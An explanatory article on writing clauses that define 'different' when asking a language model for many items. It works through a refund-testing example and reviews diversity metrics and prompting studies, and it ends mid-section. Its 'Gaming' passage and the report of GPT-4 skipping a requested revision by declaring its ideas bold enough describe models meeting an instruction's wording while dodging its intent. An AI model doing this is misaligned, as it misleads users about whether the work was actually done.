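# Writing distinctness clauses into AI task instructions

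## What a distinctness clause is and what it has to settle

People often ask a language model for several items at once, such as ten test cases for a piece of software or twenty practice questions for a class. The request usually includes a word like "different", "unique" or "diverse", but rarely a definition of it. A distinctness clause is the part of the instruction that specifies when the items count as different. It can be a single adjective or a whole paragraph with a list of categories, a number, and a rule for what the model should do when it can't produce more distinct items.

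Take a team that has built an assistant to handle refund requests at an online shop and wants to test it before customers use it. Someone on the team types into a language model: "Give ten different test scenarios for an assistant that handles refund requests." An invented reply might begin like this:

1. Maria bought a sweater for $40 five days ago. She has not worn it and asks for her money back.
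2. James bought a kettle for $35 six days ago. He has not used it and asks for his money back.
3. Aisha bought a desk lamp for $62 four days ago. She has not unpacked it and asks for her money back.
4. Tom bought headphones for $85 last week. He has not opened the box and asks for his money back.

Six more follow the same pattern. The ten scenarios are different in that no two share a name, a product or a price, but for testing purposes they are one scenario, because every customer made a recent purchase, left the goods unused and is entitled to a refund. An assistant that handles Maria correctly will almost certainly handle Tom correctly too. None of the ten customers has missed the return deadline, lost the order number, already received a refund, or asked for the money to go to a card other than the one they paid with.

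### Functional equivalence

The objection to that reply relies on a standard stated in *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how many really different answers models give to open-ended requests. *NOVELTYBENCH* counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise they are functionally equivalent. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. Maria's sweater and James's kettle are equivalent in the same way.

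The definition refers to a user, so whether two items are distinct depends on what that user needs them for. A programmer checking whether the shop's name field handles accents would benefit from names like Zoë and Núñez, but the person testing refund decisions would not. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds on this principle. For a question with one correct answer, no difference is useful. For a maths problem, the method of solution can usefully differ, but the answer should stay the same. For a story, the useful differences are in elements such as plot, genre and setting, and for advice, they are in the point of view.

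People seem to share a rough sense of which differences matter, at least on clear cases, even when nobody spells it out, so "would likely benefit" may be precise enough to work with. In a small study by Jain and colleagues, 22 annotators labelled 105 pairs of responses. Half the annotators had only a general question about meaningful difference, and half had a description of what should count for that kind of task. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. Annotators agreed on about 90% of labels overall, and on 74% for creative writing. A model given only the word "different" may not apply this shared sense of which differences matter, and the clause is there to convey it.

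### The questions a clause answers

Six questions come up in nearly every request for several items, and the refund task raises all of them.

- What is compared? It could be the text of the scenarios or the decision each one demands of the assistant. The comparison can also stop at the edge of one reply or extend to the tests that the team already has.
- Which differences count? For the refund team, the timing of the request, the proof of purchase and the customer's entitlement would count, while names, products and prices would not.
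- How many items does the user want?
- What should the model do if it cannot find that many? Without an instruction it may fill the remaining places with repeats or inventions, which is known as padding.
- What may not come back? Candidates include scenarios from an earlier reply and the obvious case that everyone has already tested.
- Who checks? The model can review its own list, or the job can go to a second model, a program or a person.

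"Give ten different test scenarios" answers the third question and leaves the rest to the model. The answers also constrain one another. Suppose the team counts scenarios as distinct only if they lead to different final decisions, and the assistant can only approve, refuse or pass the case to a human. Then there can be only three distinct scenarios, so the team has to ask for fewer than ten or count finer differences, such as two separate reasons for a refusal.

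### Why models repeat themselves

A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text from a probability distribution, and for many requests a few typical answers hold most of the probability. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text, already makes common answers more likely than rare ones. The later training that turns the model into a helpful assistant often sharpens the distribution further. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to human raters, whose preferences steer much of that later training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the raters tended to favour the response that a pretrained model found more probable. They derive that a reward with this bias raises the original probabilities to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. If three equally good scenarios start at 0.5, 0.3 and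 0.2, then $\gamma = 3$ (a value picked for illustration) moves them to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This narrowing does not always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some data vary more than the texts they should resemble. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems from 16 models, finds heavy reliance on stock words and phrases but also a long tail of diverse work, so there are still rare answers for a well-written request to elicit.

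### Three measures of difference

To find out whether a clause worked, one needs a way to score a set of items. Three measures recur in the research.

The most direct measure is the number of equivalence classes, or distinct-$k$, found by sorting $k$ outputs into groups of functionally equivalent items and counting the groups. If seven of ten refund scenarios are routine approvals, two are late requests and one involves a different card, distinct-10 is 3. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 models and sorted the outputs with a trained classifier. The averages were 2.88 for GPT-4o, 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.74 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports low counts for newer models, with 3.67 for GPT-6-Sol and 2.30 for Gemini 3.7 Flash when the models see only the question. These figures are not directly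 comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions differ and a language model did the sorting. But the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the low counts, since Tan and colleagues kept only questions that drew varied answers from a model in a preliminary test.

The number of groups doesn't reflect how evenly the items are spread among them. Ten items split seven, two and one form three groups, as do ten split four, three and three. Tan and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy of the group sizes, which is 1.16 bits for the first split and 1.57 for the second. The count also doesn't reflect how far apart the groups are, and it depends on who draws the boundaries. A request on day 29 of a 30-day return period resembles one on day 30, which resembles one on day 31, yet the requests on days 29 and 31 call for opposite decisions. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues compare each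 new output with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and place it in the first group that matches, so a chain like this could yield different counts depending on the order of the outputs and which members are drawn.

Mean pairwise embedding distance doesn't require sorting items into groups. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of items. Three scenarios with pairwise distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 score 0.6. The calculation takes little compute and needs no judge, which probably explains its popularity, but it can give a higher score to a set that contains duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Four piles of four identical points, one pile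 in each corner, score 0.91, while 16 points spread evenly over the square score 0.71.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on collections in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them and how far apart the categories were. They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. Their collections held 10,000 items each, so this advice applies to a list of ten only by analogy, though the counterexample with the piles applies directly. They also found that results vary with the choice of embedding model, and that an embedding built to capture style misses differences in meaning. The refund team is likely to have the opposite problem, because a general-purpose embedding will usually put some distance between a sweater and a kettle, and so give the invented reply credit for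 a difference that the testers do not care about.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. The user first supplies a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two with nothing in common. The similarities of all pairs among $n$ items form a square matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are $n$ numbers that are never negative and sum to 1, and the score is

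$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Two items score 1 if they are identical and 2 if they are completely dissimilar. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the pair counts as about 1.75 different items.

The following values come from applying all three measures to ten scenarios, assuming for simplicity that items in the same group are identical (distance 0, similarity 1) and items in different groups have nothing in common (distance 1, similarity 0).

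| Sizes of the groups | Distinct-10 | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.51 | 2.23 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 2.97 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Mean distance ranks a set of two scenarios, each written five times, above a set of three scenarios. The other two measures reverse that ranking, and only distinct-10 gives the third and fourth rows the same score.

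The Vendi score has faults too. It depends on a similarity function, which determines which differences count, just as the clause does for the request. If the function compares general embeddings of the text, the sweater and the kettle again count as variety. The score can also move in the wrong direction. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, three points lie on a circle, and moving the third further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They require a measure to rise when items move apart, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly with the distances. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three requirements, and the two they constructed to do so take too much computation to use in practice. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a measure in *Geometric Kernel Diversity* that meets all three for points in ordinary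 Euclidean space, together with a fast approximation. For a list of ten scenarios, a person can read the list alongside the score.

None of the three measures assesses quality. An absurd scenario, such as a customer demanding a refund for the Moon, would probably raise all three. Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score together with a measure of quality, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report a second figure that weights each new answer by its quality.

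### Gaming

Gaming a clause means meeting its wording without giving the difference its author wanted. The invented refund reply is an example, with the word "different" as the wording it meets. The same reply would also satisfy a clause that looks stricter, such as "each scenario must involve a different product". Ten paraphrases of Maria's request would satisfy a clause that asked for varied wording.

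The term implies no intent on the model's part. A model whose probability is concentrated on one typical scenario tends to produce that scenario with a new name in it, because that text is likely and fits the instruction. Something similar happens even when nobody has asked for variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed an open model family, Olmo 3, through successive stages of training and drew 16 answers to each prompt. Across 15 tasks, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 after pretraining to about 1.8 in the finished versions that had gone through all the later training stages, while a measure of how varied the wording was held steady or rose. On story prompts, in the version trained to reason before answering, the wording measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.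 The models were small by current standards, and both distance and Vendi have the weaknesses described above, but the divergence is large. Such a model already supplies fresh wording without a clause requesting it.

Anyone drafting a clause can therefore test it before using it, by writing the lowest-effort reply that would satisfy the words. If the refund testers would keep only one scenario from that reply, the wording needs more work.

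## Plain requests for variety and how much they achieve

The simplest distinctness clause is a single word, such as "diverse", "creative" or "different". Some request is better than none, according to Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school. "If you don't solve for it explicitly, you won't get it," he said of diversity in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal. He was commenting on a reanalysis of experiments in which people worked separately to invent a toy from a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% from people who worked without it. A little earlier, Terwiesch had helped to test how explicit a request has to be.

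### Thirty-five prompts for one task

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compared 35 prompting strategies on one task, mostly using the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their base prompt asked for 100 new physical products for American college students that would retail for less than about $50, and did not mention variety. For nearly every strategy, they collected ten lists of 100 ideas and averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of ideas in a list. Cosine similarity is 1 minus the usual embedding distance and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a lower average means a more varied list. They compared the results with 100 randomly chosen ideas from Wharton MBA students.

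| Source of the ideas | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| List, revise, then describe (newer model) | 0.255 |
| "Creative Entrepreneur" persona | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs persona | 0.368 |
| "Think Bold" | 0.371 |
| Offer of a tip | 0.374 |
| Base prompt | 0.377 |
| *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming, included in the prompt | 0.387 |
| Information about the similarity of existing ideas | 0.432 |

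The gap between the base prompt and the students is 0.134. "Think Bold" closes about 4% of it, and the creative entrepreneur, the best strategy run on the original model, closes about 22%. Meincke and colleagues put the smallest statistically significant difference at roughly 0.01, so the results for "Think Bold", the tip and even Steve Jobs (whom the paper's introduction presents as effective) could be noise. Giving the model information about similarity scores produced the least varied lists, and such scores don't specify which kind of difference the user wants.

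Adding adjectives didn't help either. The study added each of four modifiers separately to three persona prompts, including requests for ideas that were "good", "bold" or "diverse and bold". Of the twelve resulting prompts, ten produced more similar ideas than the same persona without the modifier, one made no difference, and one lowered similarity by 0.001. Plain wording has had a modest effect on newer models too. An instruction to "stand out from other responses" raised mean pairwise distance by 0.04 to 0.06 in three models from 2025 and 2026 (the section on category coverage has the details).

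### Asking for a revision

The strategy that came close to the students' variety split the work into three steps, an approach known as chain-of-thought prompting. The model first listed 100 short titles. It then checked whether the ideas were different and bold, and revised them to be bolder and more different. Finally, it wrote the descriptions. The prompt still did not define "different", but it made the model apply the word to a finished list.

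The score of 0.255 probably flatters this prompt. The original GPT-4 could not hold such a long exchange, so Meincke and colleagues ran it on a later preview model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the table therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the model. A follow-up by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, suggests that the model accounts for much of it. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with no special prompting at all, scored 0.756 on a scale of 1 minus similarity, where the students scored 0.773. When the follow-up tried a similar three-step prompt on GPT-4o and kept the model fixed, the score rose only from 0.679 to 0.698, about a fifth of the way to the students. (A later model is not always a more varied one. The reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 0.495, with a disproportionate number of desk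 organizers.)

A second result from 2024 does compare the two prompts on the same model. Meincke and colleagues generated about 1,200 ideas in one session with each prompt, repeated this five times, and counted an idea as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea reached 0.8. From the rate of repeats they estimated how many unique ideas each prompt could ever produce, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a pond by marking the ones they catch and seeing how often they catch them again. If a pool holds $T$ equally likely ideas, then $N$ random draws yield about

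$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

unique ones. With $N = 1200$, a pool of 4,700 implies 11.7% repeats and a pool of 3,700 implies 14.6%. The paper reports 11.7% repeats and about 4,700 ideas for the three-step prompt, and 13.8% and about 3,700 for the base prompt, so its calculation must be close to this one.

The increase of 1,000 ideas rests on a difference of only two percentage points in repeats, and on some shaky assumptions. The calculation assumes independent draws, but the model could see its earlier ideas as it wrote. The threshold for counting two ideas as different is also generous. The paper calls a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, with a similarity of 0.74, "almost identical", yet the count would treat them as two ideas. The advantage of the three-step prompt was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and had gone by about 750, so it is weak evidence about how the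 prompt would affect a list of ten.

In about 15% of runs, the model skipped the revision and replied that its ideas were already bold enough. Meincke and colleagues left these runs out of the final figures, but anyone who uses the prompt will get them. They are a clear case of gaming, because the instruction was to change the ideas "as needed", and the easiest way to satisfy that wording is to conclude that no change is needed.

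The authors acknowledge other limits. They tested one product task, mainly on one family of models, and expect that the prompts would rank differently on another task. They did not check whether variety reduced quality. The comparison also favored the students, whose pool combined the work of separate people and was probably more varied than any one person or team could manage. Embeddings might also reflect style and length as well as content. To test this, the follow-up used a model to rephrase all the human and AI ideas, and 80% to 90% of the difference in diversity between GPT-4 and the students remained.

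### Bold ideas can all be alike

Unlike "different", the words "creative" and "bold" describe each item on its own, so a set can become bolder and less varied at once. Terwiesch and colleagues saw this when they told GPT-4o to make each idea in a pool of 100 bolder, and then repeated the instruction. The diversity score fell from 0.679 to 0.575. Many of the revised products had gained the same sort of feature, often a scent.

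A tester who asks for "creative" refund scenarios runs the same risk. The model might give every customer an unusual reason for the return but still make all ten eligible for a refund and within the deadline. If the tester wants the scenarios to differ from one another, the request has to refer to the set as a whole.

### What a definition adds

Asking for a "different" response doesn't specify what should differ, and Jain and colleagues measured how much specifying it helps. They had each model answer 344 prompts five times each, with its earlier answers visible. The plain follow-up request was "Can you generate a different response?" The defined version named the kind of difference that suits the type of task. For a maths problem, it began "Can you solve the problem using a different strategy?" Three language models then judged which of the five answers were functionally equivalent, giving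 a count of distinct answers from 1 to 5.

The table shows the eight task types, the difference specified for each in the defined request, and the average counts for GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model.

| Type of task | What should differ | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, defined | Claude, plain | Claude, defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Nothing but wording | 2.19 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
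| Several correct answers ("Name one Spanish-speaking country") | The answer | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice, such as a die roll | The option | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | The method | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Open problem or design | The solution or method | 1.84 | 2.82 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
| Factual enquiry | The factual perspective | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
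| Creative writing | Elements such as tone, genre and theme | 2.44 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | The viewpoint | 2.84 | 3.20 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

A plain request is sometimes enough. When the task is to name a country or roll a die, only one thing can reasonably differ, and both models varied it almost perfectly. The plain request also produced much of the gain on advice. Without any request for variety, GPT-4o gave 1.19 distinct answers out of five at its middle randomness setting. Asking for "different" answers raised that to 2.84, and the definition added only 0.36 more. The definition helped most where responses can differ in many ways. It doubled Claude's count for factual enquiries and raised its count for creative writing by more than half. On maths problems, the definition helped Claude a good deal but GPT-4o hardly at all, perhaps because a second valid method is hard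 to find even when the model is told to look for one.

In the first row, a lower number is better. Most of those questions were about obscure facts, such as which project won a particular software award in 2014. GPT-4o named two different winners, so at least one must be wrong. GPT-4o already gave 2.11 different answers without being asked for variety, so the plain request did not cause most of this variety. Claude did worse with the plain request, which raised its count from 1.28 (at its highest randomness setting) to 1.60. The defined request told the models to keep the answer the same, and the counts fell nearly to 1. This makes the answers consistent but doesn't ensure they are correct, because a model that can see its first answer can repeat its mistakes.

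The defined requests also repeated the original prompt and asked for a self-contained answer, which the plain one did not, so some of the gain could come from those additions. A second experiment, in which the models wrote all five answers at once, largely avoids this problem because its plain and defined instructions differed only in how they described the variety. Claude's count still rose from 3.05 to 4.20 for creative writing and from 3.50 to 4.32 for advice, though the gain on factual enquiries was smaller, from 2.00 to 2.61.

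The other weakness, which is harder to remove, is that the judges used the same definitions as the instructions. A model told to vary tone and genre received credit for doing that, so the scores partly measure how well the model followed instructions. They also measure more than that, because the judges agreed with people who had seen no definitions. This agreement was strong overall but weakest for creative writing, where one of the three judges reached a correlation of only 0.67.

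Quality also fell somewhat as variety increased. On a five-point scale, Claude's answers to open problems averaged 4.59 with the plain request and 4.22 with the defined one, while GPT-4o's fell from 4.42 to 4.26. Jain and colleagues consider this trade-off small, and for a test suite it probably is, if someone discards the weak scenarios.

### Why the cheapest difference wins

Claude's wording suggests how a model responds to the word "different" on its own. Jain and colleagues also measured vocabulary diversity, the share of words in two responses that appear in only one of them. The figures below show it alongside the number of distinct answers.

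| Claude 4 Sonnet | No request | Plain request | Defined request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: vocabulary diversity | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Maths: distinct methods | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Factual enquiry: vocabulary diversity | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Factual enquiry: distinct perspectives | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |

The plain request mostly changed the words. The definition then changed the method or the perspective, while the words stayed about as varied as before. This pattern is not universal, since GPT-4o's vocabulary diversity on maths fell after the plain request.

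It is what one would expect, though, from a system that favours probable text. Suppose a model has written Maria's sweater scenario, and its next scenario would be another routine approval with probability 0.80, a late request with probability 0.12, and a refund to a different card with probability 0.08 (invented figures). An instruction works roughly like a filter $C$ on the possible continuations, and those that pass it keep their relative probabilities:

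$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)}{p(C)}.$$

If $C$ is "different from the last one", James and his kettle pass, and so does Maria's story in an angrier tone or at twice the length. The filter removes little more than exact copies, so the next scenario is still a routine approval about 80% of the time. If the clause instead rules out a second routine approval, only the other two kinds remain, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. Real models follow instructions less exactly than this, but they will still probably respond to a plain request by changing the name, tone or length.

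The refund team could have added the sentence "Two scenarios are different only if the shop's rules require a different decision, or the same decision for a different reason." The study's eight definitions would have worked less well, because a scenario for testing software is not quite a story, a problem or a piece of advice. For example, "vary the tone and genre" would have produced ten routine approvals written in different styles.

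A model can also satisfy the new sentence with little effort. It could write one scenario in which a customer is refused for returning a sweater 31 days after purchase and another in which the customer is refused after 45 days, and present these as two reasons. It could also write nine scenarios about the return deadline and the condition of the goods and none about proof of purchase or payment cards, because the sentence includes a test for difference but no guidance on where to look for it.

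## Naming the axes along which items must differ

Naming axes of variation shows the model how items can differ. An axis is a property that should vary across the items, such as the proof of purchase a customer can show. The clause lists a few axes with their possible values and sets the number of axes on which any two items must differ.

### From properties to combinations

The choice of axes starts from what the list is for. The refund team can ask of each property whether changing it might expose a new mistake in the assistant. Names and products fail that test, but these four properties pass:

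| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Reason | changed mind; arrived damaged; wrong item sent; stopped working; never arrived |
| Proof | order number; bank statement only; none |
| Shop's policy | inside; outside |
| Customer's behaviour | polite; angry; contradicts earlier statements; wants the money on a different card |

Anger shouldn't change the shop's decision, but it belongs in the table because an assistant might give way to an angry customer.

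Taking one value from each row gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 combinations, but some may be impossible. For example, if the shop refunds every missing parcel, "never arrived" cannot go with "outside policy", which rules out 3 × 4 = 12 combinations and leaves 108. It's best to rule out combinations sparingly, because testers often want unusual but possible cases, such as a polite customer with no proof and no right to a refund.

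The team now needs ten combinations that are well spread out. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of axes on which their values differ, so here it runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (different on everything). Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, use it in a simple selection procedure. They pick the first combination at random. For every remaining candidate they find the distance to the nearest combination already in the set, and they add the candidate for which that distance is largest:

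$$c_i = \arg\max_{c \notin S}\ \min_{c' \in S} d_H(c, c'),$$

where $S$ is the set so far and $d_H$ is the Hamming distance. On the refund axes, the first five picks could be these:

| | Reason | Proof | Policy | Behaviour | Distance to nearest earlier pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed mind | order number | inside | polite | – |
| 2 | arrived damaged | bank statement | outside | angry | 4 |
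| 3 | wrong item sent | none | inside | contradicts earlier statements | 3 |
| 4 | stopped working | order number | outside | different card | 3 |
| 5 | never arrived | bank statement | inside | different card | 3 |

The third pick can't reach a distance of 4, because the policy axis has only two values and the first two picks have used both. After the fifth pick, the best available distance drops to 2. A set of six at distance 3 exists, but the procedure can miss it because it chooses the best next item without looking ahead.

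Seven at distance 3 is impossible. There are only 2 × 3 = 6 pairings of policy and proof, so a seventh scenario must repeat a pairing and can differ from its twin only on reason and behaviour. A clause that demands ten scenarios, any two of them different on three axes, therefore asks for something that doesn't exist, and the model will have to break the rule somewhere. The team can ask for two:

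"Write ten scenarios, each taking one value from each of the four lists. Any two scenarios must differ on at least two lists. Never combine 'never arrived' with 'outside policy'."

Alternatively, the team can choose the ten combinations with a spreadsheet or a short program and give the model ten rows to write up. The model then doesn't have to track how far apart the items are. Most of the evidence is about this version.

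### Twenty plans for every prompt

Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested two ways of planning a varied set, both fully automatic. In the Keyword method, a model proposes four axes for the task and eight values for each, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The prompt requires the axes to be independent, so that a value on one doesn't restrict the choice on another. The selection procedure picks 20 combinations, which typically differ on at least two axes. The model is told to write one answer from each combination so that a reader can identify every value from the text alone.

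In Diverse Outline, the model writes 20 short outlines in a single response, each a list of four to six keywords covering tone, format, perspective and focus. The prompt states that no two outlines should share more than one keyword. This is close to a distance rule in words, although the method has no fixed axes and calculates no distances. The model then writes an answer from each outline.

The tests covered five kinds of task: stories, poems, debating points, everyday questions from users, and *NOVELTYBENCH*. There were 100 prompts for each, except for 41 debate topics, and four models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3 and the small Qwen3-4B) gave 20 answers to every prompt. Another model, GPT-5.3-Chat, rated how different each pair of answers was on a scale from 1 to 10. These are its average ratings for the stories:

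| Model | Same prompt 20 times | Keyword | Diverse Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.96 | 6.16 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.31 | 6.93 | 8.07 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 2.46 | 6.15 | 7.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.89 | 5.74 | 6.51 |

Both methods also raised the ratings for poems and debating points on all four models. The same judge's quality scores mostly held steady or rose, though the score for GPT-5-mini's poems fell from 8.30 to 7.94 with Keyword.

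Meaningless random variation did much worse. In one comparison method, the model writes a random string of characters, then uses it as a seed for its answer. GPT-5-mini's stories scored 3.55 with this method, lower than when the model simply received the same prompt 20 times.

The study did not test a plain request for 20 different answers in one list. Its main baseline is a prompt with no instruction about variety, so the table probably overstates how much naming the axes improves on just asking for "different" answers.

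### How much of a plan reaches the text

A plan is useful only if the model carries it out. Zhang, Xin and Zhong measure this with a transmission score. Let $X$ be the request, $Z$ the plan and $Y$ the finished answer, and let $H$ stand for entropy, the average unpredictability of something in bits. The score is

$$T = \frac{H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)}{H(Z \mid X)}.$$

The numerator measures how much knowing the plan helps predict the answer, and the denominator measures how much the plans vary. A score of 0 means the answers are unrelated to the plans, and a score of 1 means someone could work out each plan completely from its answer.

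The score is estimated by splitting 20 plans into two groups of ten. For each answer from one group, the calculation compares the probability the model assigns to the text given its own plan with the average probability given the ten plans in the other group. If the plan shaped the answer, the first probability is much higher. The calculation needs access to a model's probabilities, and the published scores are for Qwen3-4B only.

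| Task | Diverse Outline | Keyword | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.003 |
| *NOVELTYBENCH* | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.006 |
| Debating points | 0.565 | 0.457 | 0.002 |
| Stories | 0.463 | 0.388 | 0.003 |
| Poems | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.000 |

The gap between meaningful plans and random strings is so large that it's hard to see how any flaw in the method could produce it. The individual values are less reliable. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the plan survived, because the estimate divides a figure per token of answer by a figure per token of plan (a token is a word or part of one), and an answer of about 200 words is far longer than a few keywords. Averaging over only ten plans also pushes the estimate of $H(Y \mid X)$ upwards, as the paper acknowledges. The score also doesn't predict judged variety across tasks. With Keyword, Qwen3-4B's poems rose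 from 2.46 to 6.36 on the judge's scale and its answers to everyday questions from 2.11 to 5.77, although the transmission score for the poems was only about a third of the score for the answers.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong found more direct evidence that the plans cause the variety. They used the Keyword method but forced all the plans for a prompt to share the same value on one axis, then on two, and so on up to all four. As the plans became more alike, the embedding distance between the answers fell in proportion. The variety therefore depends on values that differ from item to item, and a long description that stays the same for every item doesn't help and can even reduce variety. Repeated answers from one fixed plan were more predictable than answers to the bare prompt, which makes sense because a plan settles choices the model might otherwise make in several ways.

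For the refund team, a customer's anger would also contribute far more to the transmission score than a missed deadline, even though the date determines whether the shop owes a refund. Anger affects the wording of every sentence, whereas a missed deadline may affect a single date.

### Visible differences that don't matter

The same blind spot may explain an odd result on *NOVELTYBENCH*. With GPT-5-mini, the judge's rating of how different the answers were rose from 2.88 for the repeated prompt to more than 7 for Diverse Outline. The number of equivalence classes, which counts answers that are different in a useful way, hardly moved:

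| Classes among 20 answers | Same prompt 20 times | Keyword | Diverse Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 15.25 | 16.46 | 16.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.87 | 17.41 | 18.04 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14.48 | 15.13 | 15.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.96 | 13.21 | 13.85 |

Some of this has innocent explanations. The count cannot exceed 20, so GPT-5-mini had room for fewer than five more classes. Two answers already in separate classes can also move further apart on a ten-point scale, and that may be a real improvement. Some prompts gained far more than the average. GPT-5-mini's 20 answers to a request for one popular name for a baby boy in Papua New Guinea formed only two classes, while the planned answers formed between 18 and 20.

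Still, the count sets a limit on what the axes achieved. Each prompt had 20 Keyword plans that typically differed on at least two axes, yet GPT-5-mini's answers fell into 16.46 classes on average. Three or four answers per prompt were therefore equivalent to another one despite having a different plan. For DeepSeek, planning by axes left slightly fewer classes than no planning at all. (The count has its own problems. Raising DeepSeek's randomness setting produced 19.28 classes without any plan, more than either method.)

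This happens in one of the paper's examples, which asks for the single best first phone for a teenager. Without a plan, GPT-5-mini recommends the Google Pixel 7a all 20 times. The planned answers are better because they name several other phones, but one Keyword answer adopts a sceptical tone, adds a checklist and recommends the Pixel 7a again. In the Diverse Outline examples, a parent recommends the "iPhone SE (2022)" and a school's IT administrator recommends the "iPhone SE (3rd gen)", which are the same phone. A judge that rates overall difference will probably give these pairs some credit, but a parent choosing a phone gains little from the repetition.

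Models tend to vary tone, format and speaker because these axes apply to any request and the differences are easy to see. They matter a good deal in stories but very little in refund tests, so a high variety rating alone doesn't justify using them. A better check is to take pairs of items that differ on only one axis and ask whether the user would want both. If the answer is nearly always no, that axis should not count towards the distance between items.

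### Who should choose the axes

The model proposes the axes in the Keyword method, while a person wrote the ones in the refund table above. No study in this section compares the two approaches on the same text task, so the comparison relies on indirect evidence.

An early approach named only the kind of axis. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, wanted a range of opinions on statements such as "It's okay to have privacy". Their criteria-based prompting made the model give, along with each opinion, a word or phrase for the value behind it, such as "creativity" or "teamwork". The idea was that opinions resting on different values would differ in substance. They measured the average embedding distance between the reasons, with one worked example of ten opinions in the prompt unless stated otherwise. On 500 statements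 about social norms, the results were as follows:

| Model | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4, no worked example | 0.318 | 0.289 |

The weakest model gained the most and GPT-4 gained almost nothing. Without a worked example, the criteria made GPT-4's opinions less varied, perhaps because it wasn't clear what a criterion should look like. Prompts with five examples produced less variety than prompts with one because the models stuck more closely to the examples. These models are old and mean pairwise distance is a poor measure, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the request left the model to invent every value on the axis. Listing the values, as in the refund table, avoids this problem.

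People who can see a model's default outputs often know which differences they want, and these vary from person to person. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people sets of generated images and let them describe in their own words what should vary. For a picture of people at a table with laptops and books, one user asked for different laptops and camera angles, another for different activities, and a third for different ethnicities. Another user, looking at a comic-book panel, wanted "crazy endings". The test set contains 405 such prompt-axis pairs from 58 people.

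*T-DIG* uses a language model to turn each prompt and axis into four more detailed prompts for an image generator. Khanuja and colleagues trained a model for this, but they also tested an untrained one that received the axis in its instructions, which is the case closest to a distinctness clause. They scored each set of images separately for variation on the requested axis and for variation of any kind. The figures below are for one generator, Qwen-Image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise method disturbs the generator's internal representation of the prompt without using the axis.

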